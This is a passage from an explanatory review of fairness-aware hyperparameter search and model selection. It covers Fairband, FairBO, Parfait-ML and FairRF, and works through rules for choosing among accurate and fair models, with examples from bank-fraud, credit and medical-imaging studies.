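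Successive halving does not specify how many configurations to start with. Starting with many means judging each on very little data. Hyperband, a tuning algorithm that Fairband builds on, runs successive halving several times with different starting numbers. In the version Cruz and colleagues used, each round keeps about a third of the configurations. The first run starts with 81 configurations on 1.2% of the training data and ends with one on all of it. Later runs start with 34, 15 and 8 configurations on larger shares, and the last trains 5 on the full data from the start. In total, Hyperband samples 143 configurations using about as much computation as 24 full training runs.

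The method works only if a configuration's rank after a little training predicts its rank after full training. This assumption is well tested for performance but may not hold for fairness. On the bank-fraud data described below, Cruz and colleagues saw fairness drop sharply, and performance rise by a similar amount, as the search discarded some of the first 81 configurations and trained the rest on more data. A barely trained model may look fair only because it has not learned to tell applicants apart. FB-auto partly corrects for this by giving performance more weight in the early rounds, when performance is low, and shifting towards fairness as performance improves.

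### Fair TPE

Fairband still draws its starting configurations at random. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) uses past results to choose which configurations to try next. It splits the configurations tried so far into a good group, such as the top quarter, and the rest, and estimates how common each setting is in both groups. It then proposes settings that are common in the good group and rare in the other. If four of the five best configurations used trees less than six levels deep, but only three of the other fifteen did, TPE will mostly propose shallow trees. "Tree-structured" refers to its ability to handle settings that exist only for some model types, such as the number of layers in a neural network.

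Fair TPE makes this split on the weighted sum. The weight has to stay fixed, because changing it would alter the scores of configurations the algorithm has already learned from.

### The bank-fraud case study

Cruz and colleagues tested these algorithms on more than 500,000 applications to open a bank account, collected over six months. The models had to detect fraudsters, who made up about 1% of applicants. A false positive here is an honest applicant who is flagged as fraud and refused an account. The bank allowed the models to refuse at most 5% of honest applicants. The researchers measured performance by recall, the share of fraud that the model caught. They measured fairness by dividing the lowest false positive rate of any age group by the highest, so 100% means equal rates.

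The search covered five model types, their hyperparameters, and three ways of thinning out the honest applicants in the training data. Each algorithm had a budget of 24 full training runs, and the researchers repeated each search 15 times. They used validation data to guide the search and choose a model, and separate test data to measure the chosen model. Cruz and colleagues report these averages on the test data:

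| Search algorithm | Recall (%) | Fairness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 68.1 | 45.0 |
| Fair Random Search | 62.6 | 68.6 |
| TPE | 68.5 | 33.7 |
| Fair TPE | 59.2 | 80.0 |
| Hyperband | 68.4 | 35.2 |
| Fairband, α = 0.5 | 52.6 | 81.3 |
| FB-auto | 64.0 | 74.2 |

The main result is that FB-auto increased fairness by a mean of 111% and reduced performance by 6%, both relative to ordinary Hyperband. In absolute terms, fairness rose by 39 percentage points and recall fell by 4.4. The 6% loss is for the test data only; on the validation data, the relative loss of recall was about 10%. For the bank, switching from the Hyperband model to the FB-auto model meant approving about 411 more honest older applicants a month.

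The 111% depends heavily on the baseline. FB-auto improved fairness by 65% over random search, which happened to find fairer models than Hyperband did. In the 2020 paper, the same comparison with Hyperband on the same fraud data showed an increase of 71% for a 9% loss of recall. FB-auto's fairness was about 75% in both papers, but Hyperband's was 44% in the earlier one and 35% in the later. A search that ignores fairness can find a fairer or less fair model by chance, so FB-auto's own score is more dependable than its improvement over such a search.

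Fair Random Search trains the same kind of models as random search and differs only in how it chooses among them. This change raised fairness from 45.0% to 68.6%, four-fifths of the gain from random search to FB-auto. FB-auto's guided search added another 5.6 points of fairness and slightly better recall. A team that already tunes by random search could therefore get much of the fairness gain by measuring disparity and considering it when choosing the final model.

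The results on three public datasets lead to the same conclusion. The tasks were to find school projects at risk of missing their funding target (Donors Choose), identify people on low incomes for a hypothetical aid programme (Adult, from the 1994 US census), and predict reoffending (COMPAS). Performance in this table is precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, and all figures are again for test data.

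| Dataset | Precision, Hyperband | Precision, FB-auto | Fairness, Hyperband | Fairness, FB-auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors Choose | 53.6 | 50.7 | 35.0 | 86.5 |
| Adult | 99.0 | 91.6 | 54.1 | 90.9 |
| COMPAS | 73.6 | 70.1 | 51.2 | 90.0 |

COMPAS is by far the smallest of these datasets, and in the 2020 paper FB-auto's fairness on it fell from 97.0% on the validation data to 41.6% on the test data. Cruz and colleagues attribute the drop to the size of the dataset and to their requirement that only 2% of people who would not reoffend be flagged. With so few false positives, one or two people can greatly change a group's rate. When the 2021 paper relaxed the limit to 10%, fairness fell only from 95.8% to 90.0%.

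Cruz and colleagues also added exponentiated gradient, a method that enforces fairness, to the candidate models. It repeatedly retrains an ordinary model with different weights on its errors until the combined result meets a fairness constraint. On the fraud data, FB-auto selected LightGBM, a common type of boosted trees, in all 15 runs. On Adult, it also usually selected models other than exponentiated gradient, which was built to improve the metric in use. The researchers conclude that a team should include such methods in a search but not rely on them alone.

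### FairBO

A weighted sum suits a team that wants a compromise but has no fixed limit in mind. A team with a fairness threshold can use FairBO, which Perrone and colleagues built on Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation uses a surrogate model to predict the result of a configuration before anyone trains it. FairBO's surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives both a predicted value and the uncertainty of that prediction. Predictions are more certain near configurations that the search has already tried.

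FairBO fits one surrogate for error and another for disparity. From the error surrogate it calculates the *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a configuration would beat the most accurate fair model found so far, counting any result that is no better as zero. It multiplies this by the probability, from the disparity surrogate, that the configuration meets the threshold τ:

$$\text{value}(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \text{error}_{\text{best fair}} - \text{error}(\lambda))\big] \times P\big(\text{disparity}(\lambda) \le \tau\big)$$

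The configuration with the highest value is the next one to train. Suppose the best fair model so far has an error of 0.180, the threshold is 0.05, and the surrogates make these predictions for two untried configurations, with standard deviations after the ± signs:

| | Predicted error | Predicted gap | Expected improvement | Chance of meeting threshold | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.160 ± 0.020 | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 0.0217 | 16% | 0.0034 |
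| Y | 0.175 ± 0.010 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.0070 | 84% | 0.0059 |

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would train X, because its expected improvement is three times Y's, but FairBO trains Y because X would probably break the fairness limit. It then updates both surrogates with the result and repeats the calculation. FairBO starts the search with a handful of random configurations. If none meets the threshold, there is no fair model to improve on, so it looks only for the configuration most likely to meet it. A team can impose several fairness limits at once by multiplying the probabilities of meeting each one, which assumes that meeting one limit is independent of meeting the others.

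Perrone and colleagues tested FairBO on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. They tuned random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and linear models, and averaged the results over 10 repetitions. With the selection-rate gap limited to 0.05, FairBO found a good fair random forest on Adult five times faster than random search. In one run, ordinary Bayesian optimisation kept exploring accurate but unfair models and never met the limit. Random search met it only with a model no more accurate than predicting the most common label for everyone.

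Another experiment compared FairBO with methods designed for fairness, using linear models, a limit of 0.10 and 100 tuning runs for each method. The table compares FairBO with FERM, the best of three methods that enforce fairness during training, and SMOTE, the better of two that alter the training data.

| Validation error | Adult | German Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERM | 0.164 | 0.185 | 0.285 |
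| FairBO | 0.175 | 0.196 | 0.307 |
| SMOTE | 0.178 | 0.206 | 0.321 |

FERM builds the constraint into the training of a particular kind of model, so its lead is unsurprising. FairBO's error was within about two percentage points of FERM's, though it changed only ordinary settings, and the same procedure works for any model type. But these errors were measured on the validation data that guided the tuning, so they are all probably too low.

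Cruz and colleagues object that a search with a fixed limit targets a single compromise, which may be unattainable, and leaves the team unaware of the alternatives and what it would give up by choosing them. They add that standard Gaussian processes can't handle choices without a numerical order, such as model type, and become much slower as results accumulate. Perrone and colleagues defend the fixed limit as more efficient. They compared FairBO with two Bayesian methods that search for the whole Pareto front, giving each the same number of training runs. The two methods found a better front overall, but FairBO found more accurate models below the limit. A fixed limit is therefore more efficient when a law or policy has already set it, but wasteful if the team may later change it.

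### Evolutionary search for the fairest and least fair models

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues wanted to know which hyperparameters make models unfair, so that the people who maintain machine-learning software could warn its users. This required examples of both fair and unfair models. Their tool, Parfait-ML, looks for both ends of the range with an evolutionary search, which makes small random changes to configurations and keeps the useful results. It works as follows:

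1. Train the default configuration and put it in a pool.
2. Pick a configuration from the pool, favouring recent additions. With four in the pool, the chances from oldest to newest are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.
3. Change one randomly chosen hyperparameter, for example by raising it one step, and train the new configuration.
4. Add it to the pool if it extends the Pareto front of accurate and fair models, or the matching front of accurate and unfair ones.
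5. Return to step 2 until time runs out.

The researchers ignored models whose accuracy was more than one percentage point below the default's. They compared this search with random search and with a version that also tracked which lines of the software's code each configuration used. They ran each search ten times, for four hours each time, on every combination of model type and task.

Evolutionary search helped mainly with decision trees. In predicting high income, random search found only 158 decision trees that were accurate enough, and their gaps in true positive rate between men and women spanned 41 percentage points. Evolutionary search found 7,351, with gaps spanning 53 points. For logistic regression on the same task, both searches found thousands of acceptable models, with the same span of 23 points. An evolutionary search starts from a configuration that works and makes small changes,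 so it probably has the advantage when most random configurations are too inaccurate to use. Tracking the code made no significant difference.

To explain the results, Parfait-ML fits the small decision trees mentioned in the previous section, whose branches give readable rules for telling one cluster of models from another. For logistic regression, the most frequent setting in these rules was the solver (the numerical method that finds the model's weights), which appeared in 175 of 180 trees. But the rules don't always carry over between tasks. In the income prediction task, the newton-cg solver with an intercept (a constant term in the model) marked the cluster with more disparity between men and women. Across all the tasks, the same combination often went with low disparity. Each rule describes the models found in one search and does not establish that the setting causes the disparity.

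Parfait-ML can also search for a fair model. The researchers ran it for six minutes, about as long as exponentiated gradient needed, and compared both methods with the default settings in 24 combinations of model type and task. Parfait-ML significantly reduced the gap in true positive rates in 23 of them and lowered accuracy in one. Exponentiated gradient reduced the gap in 18 and lowered accuracy in 11.

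These counts overstate Parfait-ML's performance, partly because it chose its models on the same data used to measure them. On German Credit, its chosen decision tree and support vector machine also both had an accuracy of 70.4% and a gap of exactly zero. About 70% of borrowers in that dataset are good risks, so both models probably approve everyone. A third of the comparisons used COMPAS, where models reached about 97% accuracy. Perrone and colleagues reached only 69% with a random forest on the same data, so the version that Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues used probably contains a feature that reveals the outcome being predicted. When the outcome is known, there is little error to distribute unequally, so near-zero gaps are easy to find.

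### Searching over the data as well as the model

Most of these searches vary the model and leave the training data largely unchanged, but two systems from 2026 search over both. *FairRF* (d'Aloisio, Hort and colleagues, 2026) tunes five hyperparameters of a random forest, along with the percentage of training cases in which the recorded group is deliberately swapped, such as male for female. This percentage ranges from 10% to 100%. If half the entries are swapped, the recorded group gives the model almost no information. If all of them are swapped, the model learns the men's pattern under the label "female" and later applies it to real women.

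FairRF uses NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm for finding a Pareto front. The algorithm sorts a population of configurations into ranks. The first rank contains every configuration on the front, the second those that would be on the front if the first rank were removed, and so on. In the table of six configurations from the first section, A, B, C, E and F would be in the first rank and D in the second. The best configurations then become parents. The algorithm cuts two parents' lists of settings at the same random point and swaps the ends, so a child might get its number of trees from one parent and its maximum depth from the other. It also replaces a few settings at random. FairRF repeats this for 25 generations, which takes about ten minutes on a 32-processor machine, and returns the whole front.

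d'Aloisio and colleagues tested it on eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with 20 different data splits for each. Compared with ordinary models tuned by grid search, FairRF had the smallest selection-rate gap in seven of the eight. Against established fairness methods the results were less clear. A method that reweights the training records gave the best combinations of accuracy and selection-rate gap, and a method that adjusts a finished model's predictions did best when the measure was the average gap in true and false positive rates. There is also some doubt about the data split. In one passage the paper has the search score configurations on a validation set, and in another on the test set. If the second description is correct, the reported results are too favourable.

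Simões and Correia (2026), in *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, go further and search over the entire pipeline, including which rows and features of the training data to keep. AutoML, or automated machine learning, is software that builds and tunes models with little human input. Their evolutionary search ranks pipelines by a weighted sum of performance (80%) and fairness (20%), which is the average of three measures. Performance includes the true positive rate, because otherwise a search could achieve fairness by giving everyone the negative answer. They ran the system 150 times on each of three datasets, for 30 minutes per run, and compared it with the same system without the fairness term. On average, fairness improved by 14.5%, performance fell by 9.4%, and the chosen pipelines used 35.7% less data.

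This trade-off is worse than the one in the bank-fraud study, although the two studies use different measures and can't be compared directly. Simões and Correia's fairness scores are also likely to be noisy. Each score is the largest difference between any two groups, including groups defined by several attributes, such as young married men. In their credit-card dataset, the smallest category of one protected attribute has fewer than 15 people out of 30,000, or about three in each test set. A single prediction can then determine the score, as in the insurance study by Simson and colleagues.

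### Can fairness be automated?

All these algorithms need someone to decide which groups to compare, which measure to use, and how much performance to give up. The main objection to automated search is that software can hide these decisions in its defaults. FB-auto's formula, for example, treats one point of recall as worth about as much as one point of fairness, then adjusts the weight according to the models it happens to sample. If the search included more weak models, average performance would fall and the algorithm would give fairness less weight, even though the applicants and the harm to them had not changed. Simões and Correia chose their 80% weight because it gave the best compromise in preliminary experiments, but deciding which compromise is best is a value judgement.

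Weerts and colleagues describe several ways that automated searches for fair models can cause harm. A search optimises the measure it is given, and most fairness measures require only that two numbers be equal. An algorithm can equalise false positive rates by treating the better-off group worse, which helps nobody. An employer can equalise the rates at which men and women get interviews by inviting the least qualified women, who will then be rejected. Weerts and colleagues think such extreme solutions would rarely reach the Pareto front, but that milder versions would be hard to notice. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. A team that gets a model labelled "fair" may examine it less closely than one it built by hand.

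Automation can also draw attention away from better remedies. A team that tunes models on a fixed dataset may not think of collecting better data or changing what happens after a prediction. In criminal justice, for example, false positives would do less harm if a high risk score led to a place on a community programme instead of jail. The choice of task is also a value judgement, since a city can use the same techniques to catch benefit fraud or to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied.

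Supporters of automated search reply that most of these problems exist without it. An engineer who tunes a model by hand also chooses a measure and a compromise, often without writing either down. Weerts and colleagues argue that automation can make these choices easier to see, because a search for the whole Pareto front shows how much predictive performance would be lost with each reduction in disparity. It also makes experiments easy enough to run that the people affected can look at results and revise what they mean by fair. Well-designed software can prevent common mistakes, such as letting test data leak into training, and warn users when a group is too small to support a conclusion. Cruz and colleagues suggest that an organisation can sometimes set the weight openly, by deciding how much it would pay to avoid one more false positive in the disadvantaged group. Otherwise, they say, it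 should show the full front to the people responsible and let them decide.

This reply is convincing for software that shows users the alternatives, but much weaker for software that returns one model chosen with a default weight. Weerts and colleagues conclude that fairness cannot be automated, though parts of the work can be. They recommend deliberately slowing users down, for example with prompts that make them justify a choice before they accept a model.

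It is still uncertain whether automated search does better than a careful engineer. Weerts and colleagues knew of no thorough comparison with manual tuning when they wrote in 2023. They were optimistic about automated search because of results from ordinary tuning, where accuracy is the only goal. They also found that researchers had tested each of nine fairness-aware systems on only one to four datasets, and that seven of the nine used the Adult dataset. They argued that good results on such datasets are not progress in fairness, because the tasks have so little connection to real decisions. Both of the 2026 systems still relied on Adult and on a Portuguese bank's marketing records. The bank-fraud study is the main exception. Its data came from real applications, and it counted honest people being refused an account as the harm, which matched the decision the bank had to make.

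## How is one model chosen from the many that were trained?

A search often ends with several models on the Pareto front. The team then needs a rule for choosing one, and reasonable rules can disagree even when nobody disputes the measurements. Suppose these four models remain:

| Model | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.850 | 0.120 |
| B | 0.845 | 0.070 |
| C | 0.835 | 0.045 |
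| D | 0.800 | 0.005 |

Four common rules choose four different models:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | A |
| Smallest gap within one percentage point of the best accuracy | B |
| Highest accuracy with a gap of at most 0.05 | C |
| Highest sum of accuracy and one minus the gap | D |

The second rule leaves only A and B, because C and D have accuracies below 0.840. The third leaves only C and D. Under the fourth, the sums for A to D are 1.730, 1.775, 1.790 and 1.795, so it selects D by 0.005.

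### What each rule assumes

A team that chooses the model with the highest accuracy gives fairness no weight, so it would accept any increase in the gap for an extra 0.001 of accuracy.

Under an accuracy tolerance of one percentage point, a lender disregards any loss of accuracy up to one point and accepts no loss beyond it. This rules out C, whose gap is more than a third smaller than B's but whose accuracy is one point lower. With a tolerance of two points, the lender would choose C. Lenders' usual tolerances are about 1 to 2%, so the choice between B and C could depend on which end of that range a lender adopts.

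A limit on the gap, by contrast, rejects a gap of 0.051 but treats 0.049 the same as zero, so a tiny difference can decide which model is chosen. If C's measured gap were 0.051 instead of 0.045, the rule would select D, which is 3.5 points less accurate. With 1,000 people in each group and selection rates near one half, the standard error of the gap is about 0.022, so a new sample could easily produce a change of that size.

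A weighted sum has no such cutoff, but it assumes a constant exchange rate between accuracy and fairness. With equal weights, one point of accuracy is worth one point of gap. Moving from C to D lowers accuracy by 3.5 points and narrows the gap by 4 points. For 1,000 applicants, half of them in the protected group, that means 35 more wrong decisions and, if the reference group's selection rate stays the same, 20 more approvals in the protected group. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how harmful the errors are and whom they affect, so equal weights are not neutral. In this example, the weighted sum selects D if accuracy has less than 53% of the weight, C between 53% and 71%, B between 71% and 91%, and A above 91%.

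The effect of the weights also depends on the scale the team chooses for each measure. A common approach is to rescale both measures so that the best candidate scores 1 and the worst scores 0. With equal weights, the team then chooses C instead of D. If the team removes D, which had already lost, and rescales again with the same weights, the winner changes from C to B.

When a single score combines performance and fairness, the units can change which model ranks first. *FairMedFM* (2024), a benchmark for medical imaging, divides a model's average performance by one plus the standard deviation between groups. Suppose one model averages 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and another averages 0.80 with 0.01. The first scores higher, at 0.83 against 0.79. If the same values are written as percentages, the second scores higher, at 40 (80/2) against 21 (85/4).

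### The worst-off group and the ideal point

Some rules look at how well a model works for each group. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the four models have these accuracies:

| Model | Reference group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.880 | 0.820 |
| B | 0.860 | 0.830 |
| C | 0.845 | 0.825 |
| D | 0.802 | 0.798 |

A *max-min* rule selects the model that performs best for its worst-served group. Here that is B, which scores 0.830 for that group. D has the smallest gap between the groups, but it is less accurate than A for both. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, and a rule based only on the gap cannot detect it.

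Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, argue that the max-min rule suits diagnosis, where an accurate result for one patient takes nothing from another. They think the gap between groups matters more when a model allocates something scarce, such as intensive care beds. But a max-min rule does not count any benefit to the better-served group, and it can select a model with a wide gap.

The result also depends on how the team measures performance. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examined a method that adjusts a model's cutoffs. The method lowered accuracy for the worst-served group by 13.3 percentage points, but lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, by only 3.2 points. Most of the apparent harm came from a change in the balance between false positives and false negatives.

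A related rule, *minimax regret*, measures how far each model falls short of the best result that any model achieved for each group, and chooses the model whose largest shortfall is smallest. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) explains that this rule can select a different point on the Pareto front. In the example, it chooses A, which falls at most 0.010 short for either group, while B falls 0.020 short for the reference group.

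Another approach is to imagine an ideal model and choose the real one closest to it:

$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{(\text{accuracy}_{\text{ideal}} - \text{accuracy})^2 + (\text{gap} - \text{gap}_{\text{ideal}})^2}$$

A team that picks the model closest to an ideal still has to define that ideal, even if it sets no explicit weights. If the ideal is perfect accuracy and no gap, B is closest, at a distance of 0.1701 against 0.1710 for C. If it combines the best values among the candidates (accuracy 0.850 and gap 0.005), C is closest. If it combines the best accuracy observed for each group, A is closest. *Balancing the Scales* (2024) used two of these definitions, choosing when to stop training by distance from a perfect model and choosing hyperparameters by distance from the best observed values.

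### How much the rule matters in practice

In MEDFAIR, Zong and colleagues tested three selection rules. They trained over 7,000 models on ten medical imaging datasets, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with a disease higher than a random patient without it. They then tuned models that used no fairness method and compared three ways of choosing among them: the highest overall AUC, the max-min rule among models on the Pareto front, and the smallest distance to the best AUC observed in each group. They repeated this for 18 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. The table gives each rule's average rank, where 1 is best.

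| Rule | Overall AUC | AUC of worst-served group | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overall AUC | 1.56 | 2.53 | 2.29 |
| Distance to ideal | 2.19 | 1.93 | 2.05 |
| Max-min | 2.29 | 1.49 | 1.65 |

Models chosen by the max-min rule did significantly better for the worst-served group than models chosen by overall AUC, and their overall AUC was not significantly worse. Zong and colleagues then used the max-min rule to compare ordinary training with ten methods that might improve fairness. None of the ten was significantly better than ordinary training on any of the three measures.

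Ranks don't show how large the differences are. Switching from overall AUC to the max-min rule raised the worst-served group's AUC by an average of only 1.1 percentage points, with gains in 14 combinations and losses in four. On the two chest X-ray datasets, which have over 200,000 images each, no gain exceeded 0.6 points. Every change of more than two points, in either direction, came from a dataset with 550 scans or fewer, so these larger changes may be mostly due to chance. The experiment may also understate the rule's effect. Training stopped when the worst-served group's AUC stopped improving, so every candidate had already been selected to some extent for that group's performance.

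*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) also found modest effects across seven image datasets, mostly of people and skin lesions. On two of the datasets, choosing among ordinary models by distance to an ideal point gave the same results as choosing by overall performance. On the other five, it narrowed the performance gap by 0.1 to 1.2 points and lowered overall performance by at most 0.35 points. The largest reduction in the gap, from 5.3 to 4.1 points on a set of skin images, was smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 2.1 points.

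Tan and colleagues then used the chosen ordinary model as a baseline for 13 other training methods. They looked first for models that performed better than the baseline for both groups, and picked the one with the smallest gap if there were several. If there were none, they accepted a model that helped the disadvantaged group at the other's expense. If that also failed, they took the model closest to the baseline from those that were worse for both groups. This rule guards against levelling down, but only on the data used for the choice. On test data, just over half of the chosen models stayed in the same category. One method seemed to help both groups on all seven datasets during validation, but did so on only two in the test.

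A model may also have to work on data from new places. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and measured gaps between patient groups in the error rates most likely to delay treatment. They excluded models that performed much worse than the best ordinary one, then compared eight selection rules in 42 settings with outside data. Choosing the model whose internal features revealed the least about a patient's age, sex or race led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The reported p-value for the difference between the rules, about 10⁻⁹⁴, exaggerates the certainty. It appears to come from comparing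 1,000 random resamples of the same results, and more resamples would make it smaller still.

All three of MEDFAIR's rules rely on AUC, which does not depend on a cutoff and can therefore miss unequal decisions. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. No model had a significant difference in AUC between racial groups. But when all groups shared one cutoff, false positive rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. They suggest examining the cutoff for each group before retraining a model.

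### When fairness measures disagree

A team may want a small selection-rate gap and a small equalized odds difference at the same time. If groups have different repayment rates, a model can satisfy both only by becoming less accurate. When a model's equalized odds difference is zero, its selection-rate gap is

$$(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times (\text{repayment rate}_{\text{ref}} - \text{repayment rate}_{\text{prot}})$$

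If 60% of the reference group and 50% of the protected group would repay, a model with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.10 in both groups has a gap in approval rates of 0.08. Reducing the gap to 0.05 while keeping error rates equal across groups requires the difference between the true and false positive rates to fall from 0.80 to 0.50. Rates of 0.75 and 0.25 would meet this requirement, but accuracy would drop from 90% to 75%. A team that cannot accept this drop has to allow either a larger approval gap or unequal error rates.

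Trained models also show conflicts between fairness measures. Among Yang and colleagues' models for identifying X-rays with no disease, models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration (how well predicted risks match actual frequencies). The correlation between the two gaps ranged from −0.45 to −0.85, depending on the protected attribute.

Averaging several measures gives a single winner but does not resolve the conflict between them. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) combines performance and fairness measures by averaging their distances from ideal values. The weight of fairness in such an average depends partly on how many fairness measures it includes. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 overlap heavily, so including all four counts much the same quality several times. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) describes the choice between incompatible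 fairness criteria as a philosophical problem as well as a mathematical one. The team has to decide which harm matters most in its setting, and can then set limits on the other measures or simply report them.

### Several protected groups

Each additional group that must meet a threshold can only reduce the number of acceptable models. If half of 500 candidates passed each of six comparisons, and the results were independent, only about eight would pass all six. Real results are seldom independent, because a change that helps one group often helps similar groups and may hurt another.

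A team could instead combine the gaps into one number, but this hides a choice about how much the worst gap should count. Suppose one model has gaps of 0.06 for each of three protected groups, and another has gaps of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.12. The second has the lower average, 0.047 against 0.060, but its largest gap is twice as big. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, show that many published methods of combining gaps are versions of one formula, the generalised mean:

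$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{gap}_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. A larger p gives large gaps more influence, and as p grows without limit, the result approaches the largest gap. With p = 2, the second model already looks worse, at 0.070 against 0.060. If every group must meet the threshold, only the largest gap matters.

If no model passes for every group, the team could divide each gap by its limit and choose the model whose largest ratio is smallest. With limits of 0.05, the team would choose a model with gaps of 0.06 and 0.03 (largest ratio 1.2) over one with gaps of 0.04 and 0.07 (largest ratio 1.4). The chosen model still exceeds a limit, so the team may do better to search again or not use a model at all.

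### Why the rule should come before the results

A manager who has seen the table of four models can choose any of them and then find a reasonable rule to justify it. Setting the rule before seeing the results makes this harder. It also removes one way for chance to influence the result, because a team that tries several rules can settle on one that happens to favor its preferred model on that sample. Teams may be tempted to do the same with fairness measures, reporting only the one that looks best.

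Researchers often don't make clear how they chose their final model. Of 17 papers that Zong and colleagues reviewed, five did not say. Another reported the best test result for each measure separately, so its accuracy and fairness figures may have come from different models. Unclear selection rules make methods hard to compare, because the choice of settings can matter more than the choice of method. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) found that several fairness methods performed about equally well once each had been tuned.

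A useful written rule specifies the measures, the groups, the data for the comparison, and any weights or limits. It also specifies how to break ties and what to do if no model passes. For example, *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) counts a fairness method as an improvement only if the AUC gap narrows and overall AUC stays within 0.02 of the baseline.

The main drawback of fixing a rule early is that the team doesn't yet know what is achievable. A limit of 0.05 may be too loose if the search finds a gap of 0.02 with almost no loss of performance, or it may rule out a much better-performing model over a trivial difference, as when C misses it by 0.001. Samad and colleagues prefer to plot financial inclusion against harm to minority borrowers and let decision-makers compare the available models. The plot shows the trade-off, but this approach also lets decision-makers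 justify a convenient choice afterwards.

A team can reduce this problem by using older data to learn which trade-offs are realistic, setting its limits accordingly, and then applying the written rule to a new search. If the result still seems unreasonable, the team can depart from the rule, provided it records the reason and the model the rule would have chosen. It should make and record this decision before looking at the test set.

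## How much can a search reduce disparity, and what limits it?

A selection rule can choose only among the models a search has found, so a team also needs to know how much fairer those models could be. Some researchers expect large reductions in disparity with almost no loss of accuracy, while others assume that fairness and accuracy conflict.

How much a search can reduce disparity depends on the team's current model. If that model is not on the Pareto front, the team can improve disparity or accuracy without worsening the other. Once a model is on the front, any further reduction in disparity lowers accuracy. The dispute is about how far ordinary models are from the front and whether anyone can find the better ones. In the bank-fraud study, FB-auto greatly improved fairness but modestly lowered recall.

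### Which combinations are attainable?

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, begin with a lender that knows who in a fixed population will repay. They measure how useful a model is to this lender by

$$U = TPR - \lambda \times FPR$$

where λ is the weight the lender gives to approving people who would default. A perfect model has a utility of 1 and a selection-rate gap equal to the difference in repayment rates. To close that gap, the lender must either refuse some creditworthy reference applicants or approve some protected applicants who would default. If it takes the cheaper option, the highest utility it can reach with no gap is

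$$U^* = 1 - \min\left[\frac{n_{\text{ref}}}{n_{+}},\ \frac{\lambda\, n_{\text{prot}}}{n_{-}}\right] \times (\text{repayment rate}_{\text{ref}} - \text{repayment rate}_{\text{prot}})$$

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would repay and default, and the other two counts are the group sizes.

In the loan example from the first section, each group has 1,000 applicants. In the reference group 600 would repay, compared with 500 in the protected group. Refusing 100 creditworthy reference applicants lowers the true positive rate by 100/1,100, or 0.091. Approving 100 protected applicants who would default raises the false positive rate by 100/900, or 0.111. If λ is 1, the first option causes the smaller loss and U* is 0.909. Either option makes 100 of the 2,000 decisions wrong, so the highest accuracy possible with no gap is 95%.

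Above 95%, some gap is unavoidable. A model with 97% accuracy makes only 60 mistakes, which can narrow the gap from 0.10 to 0.04 at best. But the bank's model in that example was only 80% accurate, so it had plenty of room. It could have closed the gap without making more errors of either kind:

| | Reference group: would repay, approved | Reference group: would default, approved | Protected group: would repay, approved | Protected group: would default, approved | Selection-rate gap |
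|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 450 | 50 | 350 | 50 | 0.10 |
| Alternative | 425 | 25 | 375 | 75 | 0.00 |

Both models approve 800 people who would repay and 100 who would default, but the alternative has a larger equalized odds difference, 0.0875 instead of 0.05. It approves 15% of the protected applicants who would default and only 6% of the reference applicants who would. For a bank that cares about both measures, the alternative is therefore not a clear improvement.

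Laufer and colleagues conclude that this mathematical limit matters only at extremely high accuracy and is unlikely to excuse a lender in practice. Their result counters the argument that no fairer model of equal accuracy can exist. As they acknowledge, it doesn't show that the lender can build one, because a real lender doesn't know who will repay. The lender has only the applicants' records, which may contain nothing that separates the 25 extra good borrowers from everyone else.

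Good results on past data don't prove that a usable alternative exists. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in one dataset and everyone in another. It has perfect accuracy on the first and no gap in approval rates between groups on the second, yet it would be useless to a lender. They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by how one can reasonably expect it to perform on future applicants.

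### Adjusted cutoffs as a benchmark

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) used real records to compare thousands of trained models with a simple alternative, taking the most accurate model and giving each group its own cutoff.

Their main tests used five prediction tasks from US census survey data, such as income and employment, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each. For each task, they trained 1,000 models by running 20 algorithms, some ordinary and some designed for fairness, with 50 random sets of hyperparameters each. They measured disparity by the equalized odds difference among the four largest racial groups. They trained 11,000 models in total, including those for further tests on fewer groups and on medical survey data.

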